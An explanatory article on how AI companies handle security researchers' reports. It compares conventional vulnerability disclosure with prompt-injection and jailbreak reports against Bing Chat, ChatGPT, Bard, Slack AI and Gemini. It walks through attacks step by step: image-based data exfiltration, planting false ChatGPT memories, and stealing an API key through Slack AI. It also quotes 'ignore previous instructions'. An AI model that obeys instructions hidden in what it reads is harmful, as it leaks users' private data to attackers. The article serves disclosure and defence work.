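# How AI companies respond to security researchers and disclose security flaws in their products

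## How software flaws are normally disclosed, and what is different about AI

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling a software maker, and eventually the public, about a weakness in a product that an attacker could use. People outside the company do much of the work, including academics, consultants, hobbyists, and staff at other firms. Over roughly thirty years, they and the software industry have settled on a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately to the software maker, allows time for a fix, and then publishes.

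Companies that sell AI products, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, now receive similar reports about their chatbots and agents. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as browsing, running code or sending email. Some of the reports describe ordinary software bugs, but others describe a model that behaved wrongly because of something it read, and the usual disclosure process fits those less well.

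Warning the public about a flaw without offering a remedy gives attackers a head start, but saying nothing leaves users unable to protect themselves. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, therefore treats disclosure as a process for reducing the attacker's advantage while the vendor deals with the flaw. The process has six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the fix.

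### One flaw, from report to advisory

WinRAR is a Windows program that compresses and extracts files. In 2025 a researcher using the name whs3-detonator found that a specially made archive could make it access folders the user had not intended. An attacker could use this to run code with the user's permissions if the user opened a malicious file or web page.

The researcher reported it through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company Trend Micro that passes reports on to vendors. WinRAR's maker, RARLAB, received the report on 5 June, according to the Zero Day Initiative's *RARLAB WinRAR Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). A vendor first triages a report, deciding whether it is valid, how severe it is and who handles it. RARLAB must have done this quickly, because it released a beta version with the fix on 10 June, according to Help Net Security's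 *High-risk WinRAR RCE vulnerability patched, update quickly! (CVE-2025-6218)*. An advisory is a vendor's public notice describing a flaw, who is affected and what to do. Coordinators often publish one too, and the Zero Day Initiative published its own on 19 June, crediting the researcher and linking to RARLAB's notice.

The flaw also got a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier that lets different tools and organisations track the same vulnerability. The Zero Day Initiative reserved CVE-2025-6218 on 17 June and published the entry on 21 June. The CVE Program's entry, *RARLAB WinRAR Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), gives the affected version (7.11), the type of weakness and a severity of 7.8 out of 10, or "High". The severity comes from CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities, which combines ratings of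 how hard an attack is and how much damage it does. This attack is simple, needs no prior access rights and gives the attacker thorough control. The score isn't higher because the victim has to open something and the malicious code runs on the victim's machine instead of arriving directly over the network.

The advisory came out 14 days after the report, which is a good result, but it did not protect everyone. WinRAR has more than 500 million users and no automatic updates, so each of them had to install the new version by hand. On 9 December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are using, with a due date of 30 December for applying the fix, according to *CVE-2025-6218 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Software without automatic updates needs an advisory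 as well as a patch, because users who have never heard of a flaw have little reason to update.

### Deadlines, and why researchers wanted them

Vendors often take longer than RARLAB did, and 90 days is a common limit. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, has a *90+30 policy* that gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor does, the team waits 30 days after the patch before publishing the details, so that users have time to update. The details of a flaw patched on day 47 would come out on day 77. If the vendor does not release a patch in time, the team publishes the details on day 90, though a vendor that is nearly finished can ask for 14 more days. When attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the limit falls to seven days.

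Vendors resisted much of this at first. In his 2007 essay *Debating Full Disclosure*, the security writer Bruce Schneier recalled that researchers used to report flaws to software companies, which ignored the reports and relied on secrecy. He argued that a flaw costs users far more than it costs the company, so the company treats it as a public-relations problem and publicity gets it fixed.

Researchers began to write their own rules. In 2000, a researcher using the name "rain forest puppy" posted a policy that gave vendors five working days to reply before the finder went public, but set no deadline for a fix, according to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*. The following year, Scott Culp, the manager of Microsoft's security response centre, called publishing flaws "information anarchy". Schneier's *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001) described the phrase as part of a wider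 campaign to restrict such information.

The best-known clash was over a 2005 talk at the Black Hat security conference, in which Michael Lynn, who had just left the company Internet Security Systems (ISS), described how to run attack code on Cisco's routers. Cisco had the slides cut from the conference materials. Cisco and ISS then sued Lynn and the conference for copyright infringement, misappropriation of trade secrets and breach of contract, and obtained a temporary restraining order, according to eWeek's *Cisco Suit Settled but Debate Rages*. In its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005), Cisco said it was "gratified" by the permanent injunction that followed, and that it objected to how the flaw was disclosed, not to its discovery. Cisco also told customers in the statement to expect an advisory within a day, which seems to support Schneier's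 point about publicity.

By 2010 Microsoft had replaced the term "responsible disclosure" with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", and in 2014 an international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, set out how vendors should receive reports and pass on fixes. Deadlines remained contentious. Google Project Zero (2019) says its researchers had earlier let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade, during which many fixes took over six months and some never arrived. By July 2025 the team had reported more than 2,100 flaws under its 90-day deadline and counted 95.5% as fixed in time. Other researchers using the same deadline would probably see a lower rate, since few have Google's name behind them and the team acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of other people's.

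Another Project Zero rule is relevant to AI. If a vendor calls a reported bug invalid or declines to fix it, the team publishes the technical details, reasoning that a bug that is not a security problem does not need to be kept secret.

### Eight tests for a vendor

In July 2026, CISA, the US National Security Agency and their counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, a guide for software manufacturers and online service providers. It is a fair statement of current expectations in conventional security, and its advice can serve as eight tests of a vendor's conduct.

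| Test | What a vendor does to pass |
|---|---|
| A findable channel | Publishes an address or form for security reports, separate from customer support |
| Clear scope | States which products and flaw types it accepts reports about, as widely as possible, and which methods it forbids |
| Safe harbour | Promises not to take legal or account action against good-faith research |
| A timely reply | Acknowledges a report within a set time, such as two to three business days, and sends updates |
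| A fix | Repairs or mitigates the flaw within a stated time and looks for others of the same class |
| A public identifier | Assigns a CVE, with a severity score and the root cause |
| An advisory | Tells the public what the flaw was, which versions it affected and what to do, with credit to the finder |
| Freedom to publish | Agrees a disclosure date and imposes no blanket non-disclosure agreement |

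The first test matters because researchers do fail to find the right address. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, which deals with US federal agencies, warns that people who cannot find an official channel may turn to their own social networks. For the same reason, the 2026 guide recommends a security.txt file, a small text file in a standard format that lists a website's security contact. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts for *FLARE-AI* and found that many AI researchers did not know about the reporting routes at OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often had two or three separate addresses for different kinds of report.

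Safe harbour matters because looking for flaws can resemble breaking in, and anti-hacking laws do not always distinguish the two. In the guide's sample wording, the vendor treats good-faith research as authorised and promises that it "will not recommend or pursue legal action related to your research". For AI products, such a promise covers only part of the risk, because researchers usually test a model through an account with the vendor, which the vendor can close without going to court.

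The tests do not include a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports. CISA and its partners suggest that vendors consider offering one. They also warn that an outside bounty platform's terms may include a non-disclosure agreement that prohibits disclosure, so even a vendor that pays generously can fail the last test.

They also warn against silent fixes, where the vendor repairs a flaw and never mentions it. A silent fix to WinRAR would harm users because they would not know to update. A chatbot runs on its maker's servers, so the maker can repair it for everybody at once, which weakens this reason for publishing an advisory. Customers may still need to know whether somebody took their data before the repair, and other vendors may have made the same mistake in their own products.

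### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Two kinds of attack account for most of the difficulty in applying these tests to AI.

In a prompt injection, an AI system follows instructions hidden in content it reads, such as a web page, email or file, as if the user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks an AI system to score CVs against a job description. One candidate has hidden text in their CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the system does so. Specialists often call this "indirect prompt injection" because the attacker never accesses the recruiter's system directly.

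A jailbreak is a way for a user to get a model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. Suppose a school gives its pupils a chatbot that explains arithmetic but refuses to do their homework. A pupil asks for a short play in which a teacher reads the homework answers aloud, and the chatbot writes the play with the answers in it.

In the recruiter's case a third party attacks the user, whereas in the homework case the user is the attacker. A conventional security team will recognise the CV trick at once, because an outsider has tampered with the output of somebody else's system. The pupil has stolen nothing and broken into nothing, and looks more like a customer breaking the terms of use. Jailbreaks can still be serious, since bypassing a safeguard that blocks help with weapons puts people outside the conversation at risk. But the difference in who the attacker is helps explain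 why vendors apply different rules to the two, and why they draw the line between them in different places.

### Why one patch rarely closes the class

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. Programs use a language called SQL to send commands to a database. If a website inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a command, a visitor can type a command where the site expected a surname, and the database will carry it out. Developers can prevent this with "parameterised queries", which send the command and the surname separately so that the database treats the surname as a value, whatever it contains. Using them everywhere prevents the whole class of attack.

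A language model has no such separation. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the CV all reach it as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from everything before it. Developers can put labels around the untrusted part and train the model to give it less weight. But the labels are also tokens, and the model has only a learned tendency to follow them, which nothing enforces. Filters are unreliable too, because one that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" will miss the same request in other words, and there are endless ways to reword it.

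David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed the way SQL injection can be, and compares it instead to the "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so it makes sense to limit what it can do once it has read untrusted text. For example, while an assistant is reading email from strangers, it should not be able to do anything its owner would not let a stranger do.

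The claim is about models. A whole product can still block some attacks that its model cannot resist. For example, an assistant with no way to send data out cannot leak a mailbox, even if a prompt injection succeeds. Vendors do close particular routes for sending data out, which fixes the reported attack, but another researcher may still find different wording and a different route. When an AI company marks a prompt injection report as fixed, that label alone does not show whether the company blocked the exact text in the report, closed the route the attack used, or made attacks of this kind less likely to succeed.

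This also complicates the usual argument for disclosure deadlines. Google Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws partly because turning one of its bug reports into a working attack takes considerable skill and work. A prompt injection report often contains the attack itself, in plain language that anyone can copy. There is still a case for setting vendors a deadline, but publishing the full text on day 90 is riskier when no complete patch is coming.

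### Reports that are hard to reproduce

Anyone with a copy of WinRAR 7.11 and the malicious archive can check whether the flaw is real. An attack on a language model, by contrast, may work on one attempt and fail on the next with nothing changed, because the model's output is usually partly random.

If an attack works one time in twenty and each attempt is independent, a triager who tries it five times has a 77% chance of seeing only failures, and may reasonably close the report as unreproducible. The triager would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. An attacker who can send ten thousand emails, however, can expect about five hundred successes. A repair is also hard to confirm, because a handful of failed attempts after the patch is only weak evidence that the flaw is fixed.

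In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) write that a basic difference between machine learning and ordinary software is that everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so a single bad output proves little. They give the example of a spam filter. A report that one unwanted email got through is almost useless to the vendor, but a repeatable method for getting past the filter is valuable. Unlike a report about WinRAR, a convincing AI report therefore needs some evidence of how often the flaw occurs.

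Most consumer models run on the vendor's servers, where users often cannot see which version they are using and the vendor may retrain or replace it at any time. Cattell and colleagues point out that once the vendor has changed the model, nobody outside can reproduce the problem. A researcher whose report the vendor rejected may therefore be unable to show later that the problem existed. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to act on a report they need to know the model, its version, the product through which the researcher reached it and the location, but that most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

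### Whether the mechanism matters

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) sets out two positions on whether AI flaws deserve different treatment. The first is that AI vulnerabilities are special because they exploit rules that a model inferred from data and fall outside the threats that security teams normally plan for, so disclosure policies should address them explicitly. The second is that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works by SQL injection or prompt injection, and existing policies already cover it.

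The outcome view is stronger on whether a report is valid. The CVE system defines a vulnerability by its effect, as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Data exfiltration (sending a victim's private data to an attacker) meets that definition however it happens. The special view is more useful once a vendor has accepted the report, because the mechanism determines how to reproduce the flaw, what counts as a fix and whether the fix will last. A company can hold both views consistently, but it is harder to defend the argument that a flaw is not a vulnerability if it is hard to fix completely.

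Jailbreaks fit the outcome test poorly. The homework chatbot, for example, leaked nobody's data and kept running as normal. Researchers who want to cover such cases tend to use the broader word "flaw", meaning any condition that lets an AI system violate a safety or security policy. Every vulnerability in an AI system is a flaw in this sense, but not every flaw qualifies for a CVE.

When an attack has no complete fix, a vendor can still measure and publish the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or test scenarios in which the attack succeeds. This figure usually appears in the system card, a document that an AI developer publishes with a model or product to report its tests, risks and safeguards. A system card covers the whole product at launch, whereas an advisory covers a single known flaw.

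## Early reports closed as safety issues, 2021 to 2024

Researchers were reporting flaws in commercial language systems before ChatGPT came out. In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues attacked translation tools, search engines and other language software by changing text in ways a human reader cannot see. Computers store text as numeric codes, and different strings of codes can look the same on screen. The team added invisible characters, swapped letters for lookalikes, and inserted control codes that delete or reorder characters. One change could make a vulnerable model much less accurate, and three could leave most models useless. An attacker could use these changes to get hate speech past a filter, for example. The attacks worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google.

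The Cambridge researchers told four suppliers of large language systems about their findings before publishing, according to *The Dynamics of Industry-wide Disclosure*, a post on their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper. They also proposed defences, such as cleaning up the text before the model reads it. In his doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, Boucher (2024) writes that more than two years later the companies had made "virtually no changes". The exception was Google Translate, which could now handle lookalike and invisible characters but not reordering codes.

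The researchers could compare this with their 2021 disclosure of Trojan Source, an attack that also used the reordering codes, but on program source code. A human reviewer saw one program and the computer ran another. The researchers told 19 suppliers of programming tools about it. Most acted, though some needed prodding. GitHub, Visual Studio Code and the Rust programming language released patches. Oracle, which maintains Java, closed the report as "Not a Bug".

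Boucher suggests several reasons why the language companies did less. Retraining a large model takes time and money, data scientists are less used to shipping urgent patches than people who build operating systems, and the press took less interest. A company's security team and its machine-learning team may also each expect the other to deal with the problem.

These explanations are plausible, but some of the difference in response probably comes from how the researchers made the two disclosures. For Trojan Source, they had two CVE numbers, help from CERT/CC and an agreed publication date, and Boucher noticed that vendors became more attentive once he added the CVE numbers to his messages. For the language systems, they simply wrote to contacts at each company, because they did not expect bug bounties to cover machine-learning flaws.

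### OpenAI's 2023 bug bounty

Boucher's guess about bug bounties was right in OpenAI's case. OpenAI opened a bug bounty programme on the Bugcrowd platform on 11 April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000 (OpenAI, 2023). The programme handled ordinary bugs quickly. According to Bugcrowd data reported by SC Media, on the first day OpenAI rewarded 14 flaws, with an average payment of $1,287.50, and researchers got a decision within three hours on about 75% of submissions.

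Most problems with the model's behaviour did not qualify. The terms put issues with the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless they also had a directly verifiable security impact on a service the programme covered. TechTarget quoted this exclusion in its coverage of the launch. OpenAI's examples included jailbreaks and getting the model to say bad things or write malicious code. It also excluded hallucinations, where a model makes things up, such as fake secrets or fake output from computer commands.

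OpenAI explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often take substantial research to address. It therefore asked people to report them through a separate form, so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

By mid-2024 OpenAI's terms extended safe harbour to research on model issues, which is more than the conventional tests require. But while OpenAI promised bounty submissions a prompt first response, a timely fix for any valid vulnerability, and credit to the first person to report it, it made no similar promises about reports sent through the form. Researchers in the bounty programme also had to keep vulnerabilities confidential until OpenAI authorised publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Google Project Zero's deadline is also 90 days, but under OpenAI's terms the vendor decided when researchers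 could publish.

### The same leak at three companies

In the month that the bounty opened, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported to Microsoft and OpenAI a way to steal data from chatbots. A prompt injection in a web page could make the chatbot include an image from the attacker's server in its answer, with the user's conversation added to the end of the image's address. The user's browser would then request the image without the user clicking on anything, and the attacker could read the conversation in the server's records.

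Microsoft fixed this flaw in Bing Chat in about ten weeks. Rehberger found that it had limited images to a short list of trusted domains, as he describes in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*. Google's chatbot Bard already had such a list, but Rehberger got around it by hosting his receiving script on one of Google's own domains. Google confirmed a fix 30 days after his report, according to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*. For a similar flaw in Vertex AI, Google's service for developers, the company accepted the report in 22 minutes and paid a reward, according to Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*.

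| Product | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 8 April 2023 | By 15 June 2023 |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | April 2023 | Web version partly in December 2023, macOS app in September 2024 |
| Vertex AI (Google) | 30 August 2023 | By 19 October 2023 |
| Bard (Google) | 19 September 2023 | By 19 October 2023 |
| NotebookLM (Google) | 4 December 2023 | By 19 April 2024 |

Google did not always fix flaws quickly. According to Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps* (2024), Google confirmed the flaw in NotebookLM, its tool for asking questions about documents, but had not fixed it after 132 days. Rehberger then published the details, and the team contacted him straight afterwards and deployed a fix.

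OpenAI took the longest to act. In November 2023 Rehberger sent it a demonstration in which a customised version of ChatGPT played noughts and crosses with the user while copying the conversation to an outside server. OpenAI closed the report two days later as "Not Applicable" and did not answer two follow-up messages, so he disclosed the flaw publicly, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw*. OpenAI added its first protection against it in December.

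These dates come mostly from one researcher's own accounts, so they don't reliably show how often vendors dismissed reports in general. But they allow a fairly good comparison between vendors, because the same person reported much the same flaw to each. They also show that the flaw was fixable and that at least two companies were willing to handle it as a security problem in 2023.

The security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in white text in an email, which made the Gemini assistant in Google's office software display a message of the attacker's choosing. Google marked the report "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", according to HiddenLayer's *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability*. Google seems to have treated a false message on the user's screen as less serious than a leak, even though it could be the first step in tricking the user into giving up a password.

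### False memories in ChatGPT

In February 2024 OpenAI introduced a memory feature in ChatGPT, which saves facts about a user and adds them to later conversations. In May Rehberger reported that other people could make ChatGPT save false memories through a prompt injection in a shared Google document or an uploaded image. In his demonstration, every instruction in the document became a memory. He could create dozens at once, and could also delete everything ChatGPT had saved about the user.

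When he tried a web page, ChatGPT read the instructions on it but did not save a memory. He got around this a few times by placing a request for an image before the request for a memory. He concluded that OpenAI had quietly added some protection to browsing, but he found none for images and connected documents.

OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" and did not consider it a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* that the attack changed data stored in the user's profile and affected all their future conversations, which he said had "nothing to do with" model safety.

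The flaw counts as a vulnerability under the CVE definition because changing someone's stored data without permission damages its integrity. Its impact also seems to be "directly verifiable" under OpenAI's own terms, since anyone checking the report could open the list of memories and see the false ones. OpenAI's position had some support, as nothing had left the user's account, ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" notice whenever it saved something, and the user could delete the false entries. But these facts affect only how severe the vulnerability is.

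In June Rehberger sent a second report, which combined the memories with the image leak. The protection OpenAI added in December checked whether an image's address was safe before the app showed it. Each app had to run this check itself, and only the web version did. The iPhone app stayed vulnerable, and the Android and macOS apps came out in 2024, also without the check.

The new attack on the macOS app went like this:

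1. The user asks ChatGPT to look at a malicious web page or document.
2. Hidden instructions make ChatGPT save a memory, which tells it to include an image from the attacker's server in its answers and to put the conversation in the image's address.
3. ChatGPT loads that memory into every new conversation, and so keeps sending the attacker whatever the user types and whatever it replies.

The image could be invisible. An ordinary image leak stopped when the conversation ended, but this one continued until the user found and deleted the memory.

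OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024, about 17 months after Rehberger first reported the image leak. He presented the attack at a conference on 20 September. That month OpenAI also extended the memory feature to free accounts and to its Team and Enterprise plans, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024).

OpenAI's fix addressed the data leak from the June report but not the memory flaw from the May report. A website or document could still plant memories, as Rehberger points out in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The address check could also still let some information through. The attack needed both flaws, but anyone who found a new way to get data out could use the remaining memory flaw to make that leak permanent too.

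### Slack AI

Slack is a workplace chat service owned by Salesforce. Its assistant, Slack AI, answers questions using the messages a user can access in public and private channels. In August 2024 PromptArmor, a company that looks for security risks in AI products, showed how someone could use Slack AI to steal a secret from a colleague's private channel.

Suppose a developer has saved an API key, a kind of password for software, in a private channel that nobody else can read. The attacker creates a public channel with no other members and posts an instruction there for the assistant to answer any request for the key with an error message and a link labelled "click here to reauthenticate", and to put the key in the link's address. When the developer asks Slack AI for the key, the assistant finds both messages and follows the instruction. If the developer clicks the link, the attacker gets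 the key. In the demonstration, the assistant's answer cited only the developer's channel, so the victim would have struggled to work out what had happened.

PromptArmor reported this to Slack on 14 August. Slack replied the next day with follow-up questions, but on 19 August it decided that the evidence was insufficient. According to PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, Slack said that the information in PromptArmor's first video was in a public channel, which all members of a workspace can search, and that "This is intended behavior".

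Slack did not call this a safety issue. It seems to have applied an ordinary security test, whether anyone had read something without permission, and by that test there was no problem. The developer was allowed to read both the private message and the public one. The harm came from the assistant treating a colleague's message as an instruction while handling the developer's secret. In a blog post, *20th August 2024*, Willison (2024) took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the problem.

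PromptArmor published on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. In a short statement the next day, Slack (2024) said that someone with an account in the same workspace could "phish users for certain data" under "very limited and specific circumstances". It added that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The attack was indeed limited, since the attacker needed an account and the victim had to click. But the statement gave little detail for an advisory, as it did not name PromptArmor or explain that the cause was prompt injection. According to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*, Slack also did not directly confirm that it had patched the flaw PromptArmor described, and its owner did not answer a question about a related risk from uploaded files.

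Six days is very short notice by conventional standards. PromptArmor justified it by saying that Slack had started letting the assistant read uploaded files on 14 August, which might give outsiders another way to plant instructions, and that administrators could turn this off only if they knew about the risk. PromptArmor had not tested an attack through files. However, Slack had already rejected the report, and Google Project Zero also publishes when a vendor does that. PromptArmor praised Slack's security team for responding promptly and trying to understand the issue.

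### Where the distinction works and where it fails

OpenAI's distinction between safety and security makes sense for much of what people report about chatbots. If a user gets a chatbot to insult them, no one else is harmed and there is no line of code to fix. If a chatbot "reveals" a password it has just made up, a security team could waste hours looking for a break-in that never happened. Bounties are also awkward for jailbreaks, because OpenAI paid the first person to report a unique vulnerability, and it is hard to say whether a reworded jailbreak is unique. It is reasonable to send all of these reports to the people who train the model. Some describe serious problems, but the security team is not well placed to fix them.

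OpenAI's rule classifies a problem by whether it appears in the model's prompts and responses. That works as long as a bad response is only text on the screen of the person who asked for it. By 2024, however, Bard could read a user's email and documents, ChatGPT kept records about people, and Slack AI searched private channels. Without the user knowing, an outsider could make a response send private data to someone else's server or change what the product had stored. Technically, this was still an issue with the content of a response.

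OpenAI's stated reason does not hold for these cases either. Nobody could directly fix the model's tendency to follow instructions in what it reads, but companies could change the products around the model. Microsoft restricted where images could come from, and OpenAI eventually did something similar. Rehberger's suggestions for the memory flaw were also product changes that did not require retraining the model, such as asking the user before deleting all memories, limiting how many ChatGPT could save at once, and not running tools automatically after it had read an untrusted document.

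OpenAI could have accepted the May report under its existing terms, which had an exception for security impact. Whoever reviewed it seems to have considered only that it involved the model's behaviour. A better question, following the outcome view that Piao and colleagues describe, is whether an outsider can read or change something that belongs to the user. The answer is yes for the false memories, the image leak and the Slack attack, and no for the insult and the invented password.

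HiddenLayer's email is harder to classify. The attacker did not take or change anything Google had stored, but did control what the assistant told its user. The question does not apply to jailbreaks, which OpenAI still excluded when it later opened a separate bounty for safety problems, the *Safety Bug Bounty*.

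## How vendors' policies came to define an AI vulnerability, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI told researchers in advance that it would not pay for most problems with a model's behaviour, but most AI companies have told them nothing about how they handle such problems. Piao and colleagues collected the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors to find out which AI flaws each vendor accepted reports about. Their study appeared at the academic conference USENIX Security in 2026 and uses data up to August 2025.

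They took their list of vendors from the market research company Gartner, using nine of its product categories, including model developers, code assistants and data science platforms. For each company, they looked for a security.txt file, searched the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, ran web searches and checked its website. They found policies at 168 of the 264 companies. The other 96, or 36%, had no channel for reports, not even an email address. About 40% of all the companies ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 21 companies gave only a contact address.

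The researchers then divided each policy into standard elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The researchers took 422 passages from those 48 policies and labelled each by topic, for example as a reason for excluding a flaw. To check the labels, two researchers separately labelled the same 100 passages. Their agreement was 0.816, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, so the labels are fairly reliable.

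They sorted the vendors into three profiles:

| Profile | Vendors | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | Nine explain in detail which AI flaws they want, 29 add AI products or flaw types to an ordinary policy, and eight send AI reports to a separate, unpaid channel |
| Silent | 115 | Accept security reports but do not mention AI, though 49 of them use a bounty platform whose form has AI categories |
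| Restrictive | 103 | Seven refuse AI reports, and 96 have no channel for any report |

"Restrictive" is a misleading name for the last group, because nearly all of these companies have published no position on AI flaws and have no channel for reporting ordinary bugs either. Only seven vendors in the whole sample explicitly refused reports of AI flaws. Companies that train the models did better than the rest. Of these, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% lacked a reporting channel, while 68% of data science platforms lacked one. These differences create a problem for researchers because many AI products run on another company's model. Someone who finds a flaw in such a product may not know whose model it uses or which of the two companies could fix it.

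### Which flaws the policies accept

The next table shows how often policies put some common kinds of flaw in or out of scope. Model extraction means copying a model by asking it many questions and studying the answers.

| Flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
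| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, with at most 14 of the 264 vendors mentioning prompt injection by name, and they depend on how each vendor words its policy. A policy that excludes "prompt injection" may still accept "access to data", and a prompt injection that leaks a mailbox fits both descriptions. Still, there is a fairly clear pattern in that vendors mostly accept a flaw when they describe it by the security rule it breaks, and mostly reject it when the complaint is about what the model wrote.

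Public complaints about AI tend to be of the second kind. Piao and colleagues examined about 320 incidents involving these vendors in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of them, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The database relies heavily on press coverage, so it probably contains too many embarrassing chatbot answers and too few little-publicised data leaks. Even so, most people harmed by what a model wrote could not have used these programmes to report it.

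Vendors that accepted AI flaws generally paid for them as they did for other bugs. Only 33 bounty programmes published what they paid for AI flaws. Twenty used their normal scale, nine paid more than they did for most conventional flaws of the same severity, and four paid less. No vendor's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for a conventional one.

Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% also included safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. This is probably because companies with more developed policies are also the ones that have addressed AI. Only about a fifth of all 264 vendors, including those without a policy, offered safe harbour.

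### How the rules changed

Piao and colleagues used archived copies to trace 205 AI-related changes to 46 vendors' policies between 2018 and 2025. The earliest was in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. They date the next to 2020, when the software company Asana said it would consider prompt injection reports. This date is probably wrong, because they give both March and June for it, and the term "prompt injection" only came into use in 2022.

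Most of the policy changes came after ChatGPT's release. Seven companies changed their rules in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025. More than half of the changes concerned scope, and companies usually decided which reports they would accept before deciding how much to pay for them. Some flaws were known for years before any vendor put them in scope. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor put such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

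Microsoft had started thinking about the problem before most. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a guide for triaging flaws in machine-learning systems, to supplement the "bug bar" that Microsoft uses to rate ordinary flaws. In August 2023 the company announced severity ratings for AI flaws, partly so that outside researchers and its own engineers could discuss a report in the same terms (Microsoft, 2023).

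These policies do not show how companies handle the reports they receive. The study classifies Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, as silent, but Cursor has patched a flaw that let attackers use prompt injection to run code of their choice. OpenAI's terms had an exception for security impact that could have covered the false memories in ChatGPT, but OpenAI closed that report. Policies also do not show how long fixes take or how many valid reports a company rejects. Ten of the vendors ran private bounties whose rules only invited researchers could see.

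### The reasons for exclusion

Piao and colleagues also recorded the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI flaws. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five said the problem could not be reproduced reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch it. Google's further reason for excluding jailbreaks was that they usually affect only the user's own session.

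Everyone in the field expects language models to follow some instructions that they should ignore. But users can reasonably expect a product built on one not to send private messages to strangers. Slack called its assistant's behaviour "intended" in 2024, then deployed a patch the day PromptArmor published.

The argument is stronger when the user has knowingly accepted a risk. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and another program may then run one of those files. Under its bounty terms of May 2026, Anthropic treats this as the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on. That is defensible if users understand the risk. Anthropic may also pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a security risk, which seems sensible when a product works as designed but may surprise people.

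A related reason is that the vendor already knows about the flaw. In November 2025, Google listed data exfiltration and code execution through prompt injection as "known issues" in Antigravity, its AI coding tool, so reports about them earned no reward, although Google said it was working on fixes (Willison, 2025). "Data exfiltration through prompt injection" covers many different bugs, whereas the normal practice is not to pay twice for the same bug. Google did pay for another Antigravity flaw, which Pillar Security reported in January 2026. Attackers could reach it through prompt injection, and it worked even in the tool's Secure Mode. Google patched it in 53 days, according to CyberScoop, which also reported the bounty.

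In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) explain that it is hard for Google to assess what a jailbreak does to users because it harms only the user's own session. This reason holds for the homework chatbot, but not for prompt injection or for a jailbreak that helps somebody make a weapon. They accept that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects". They also object that duplicate reports are hard to identify, which matters because Google, like OpenAI, pays only the first person to report a bug.

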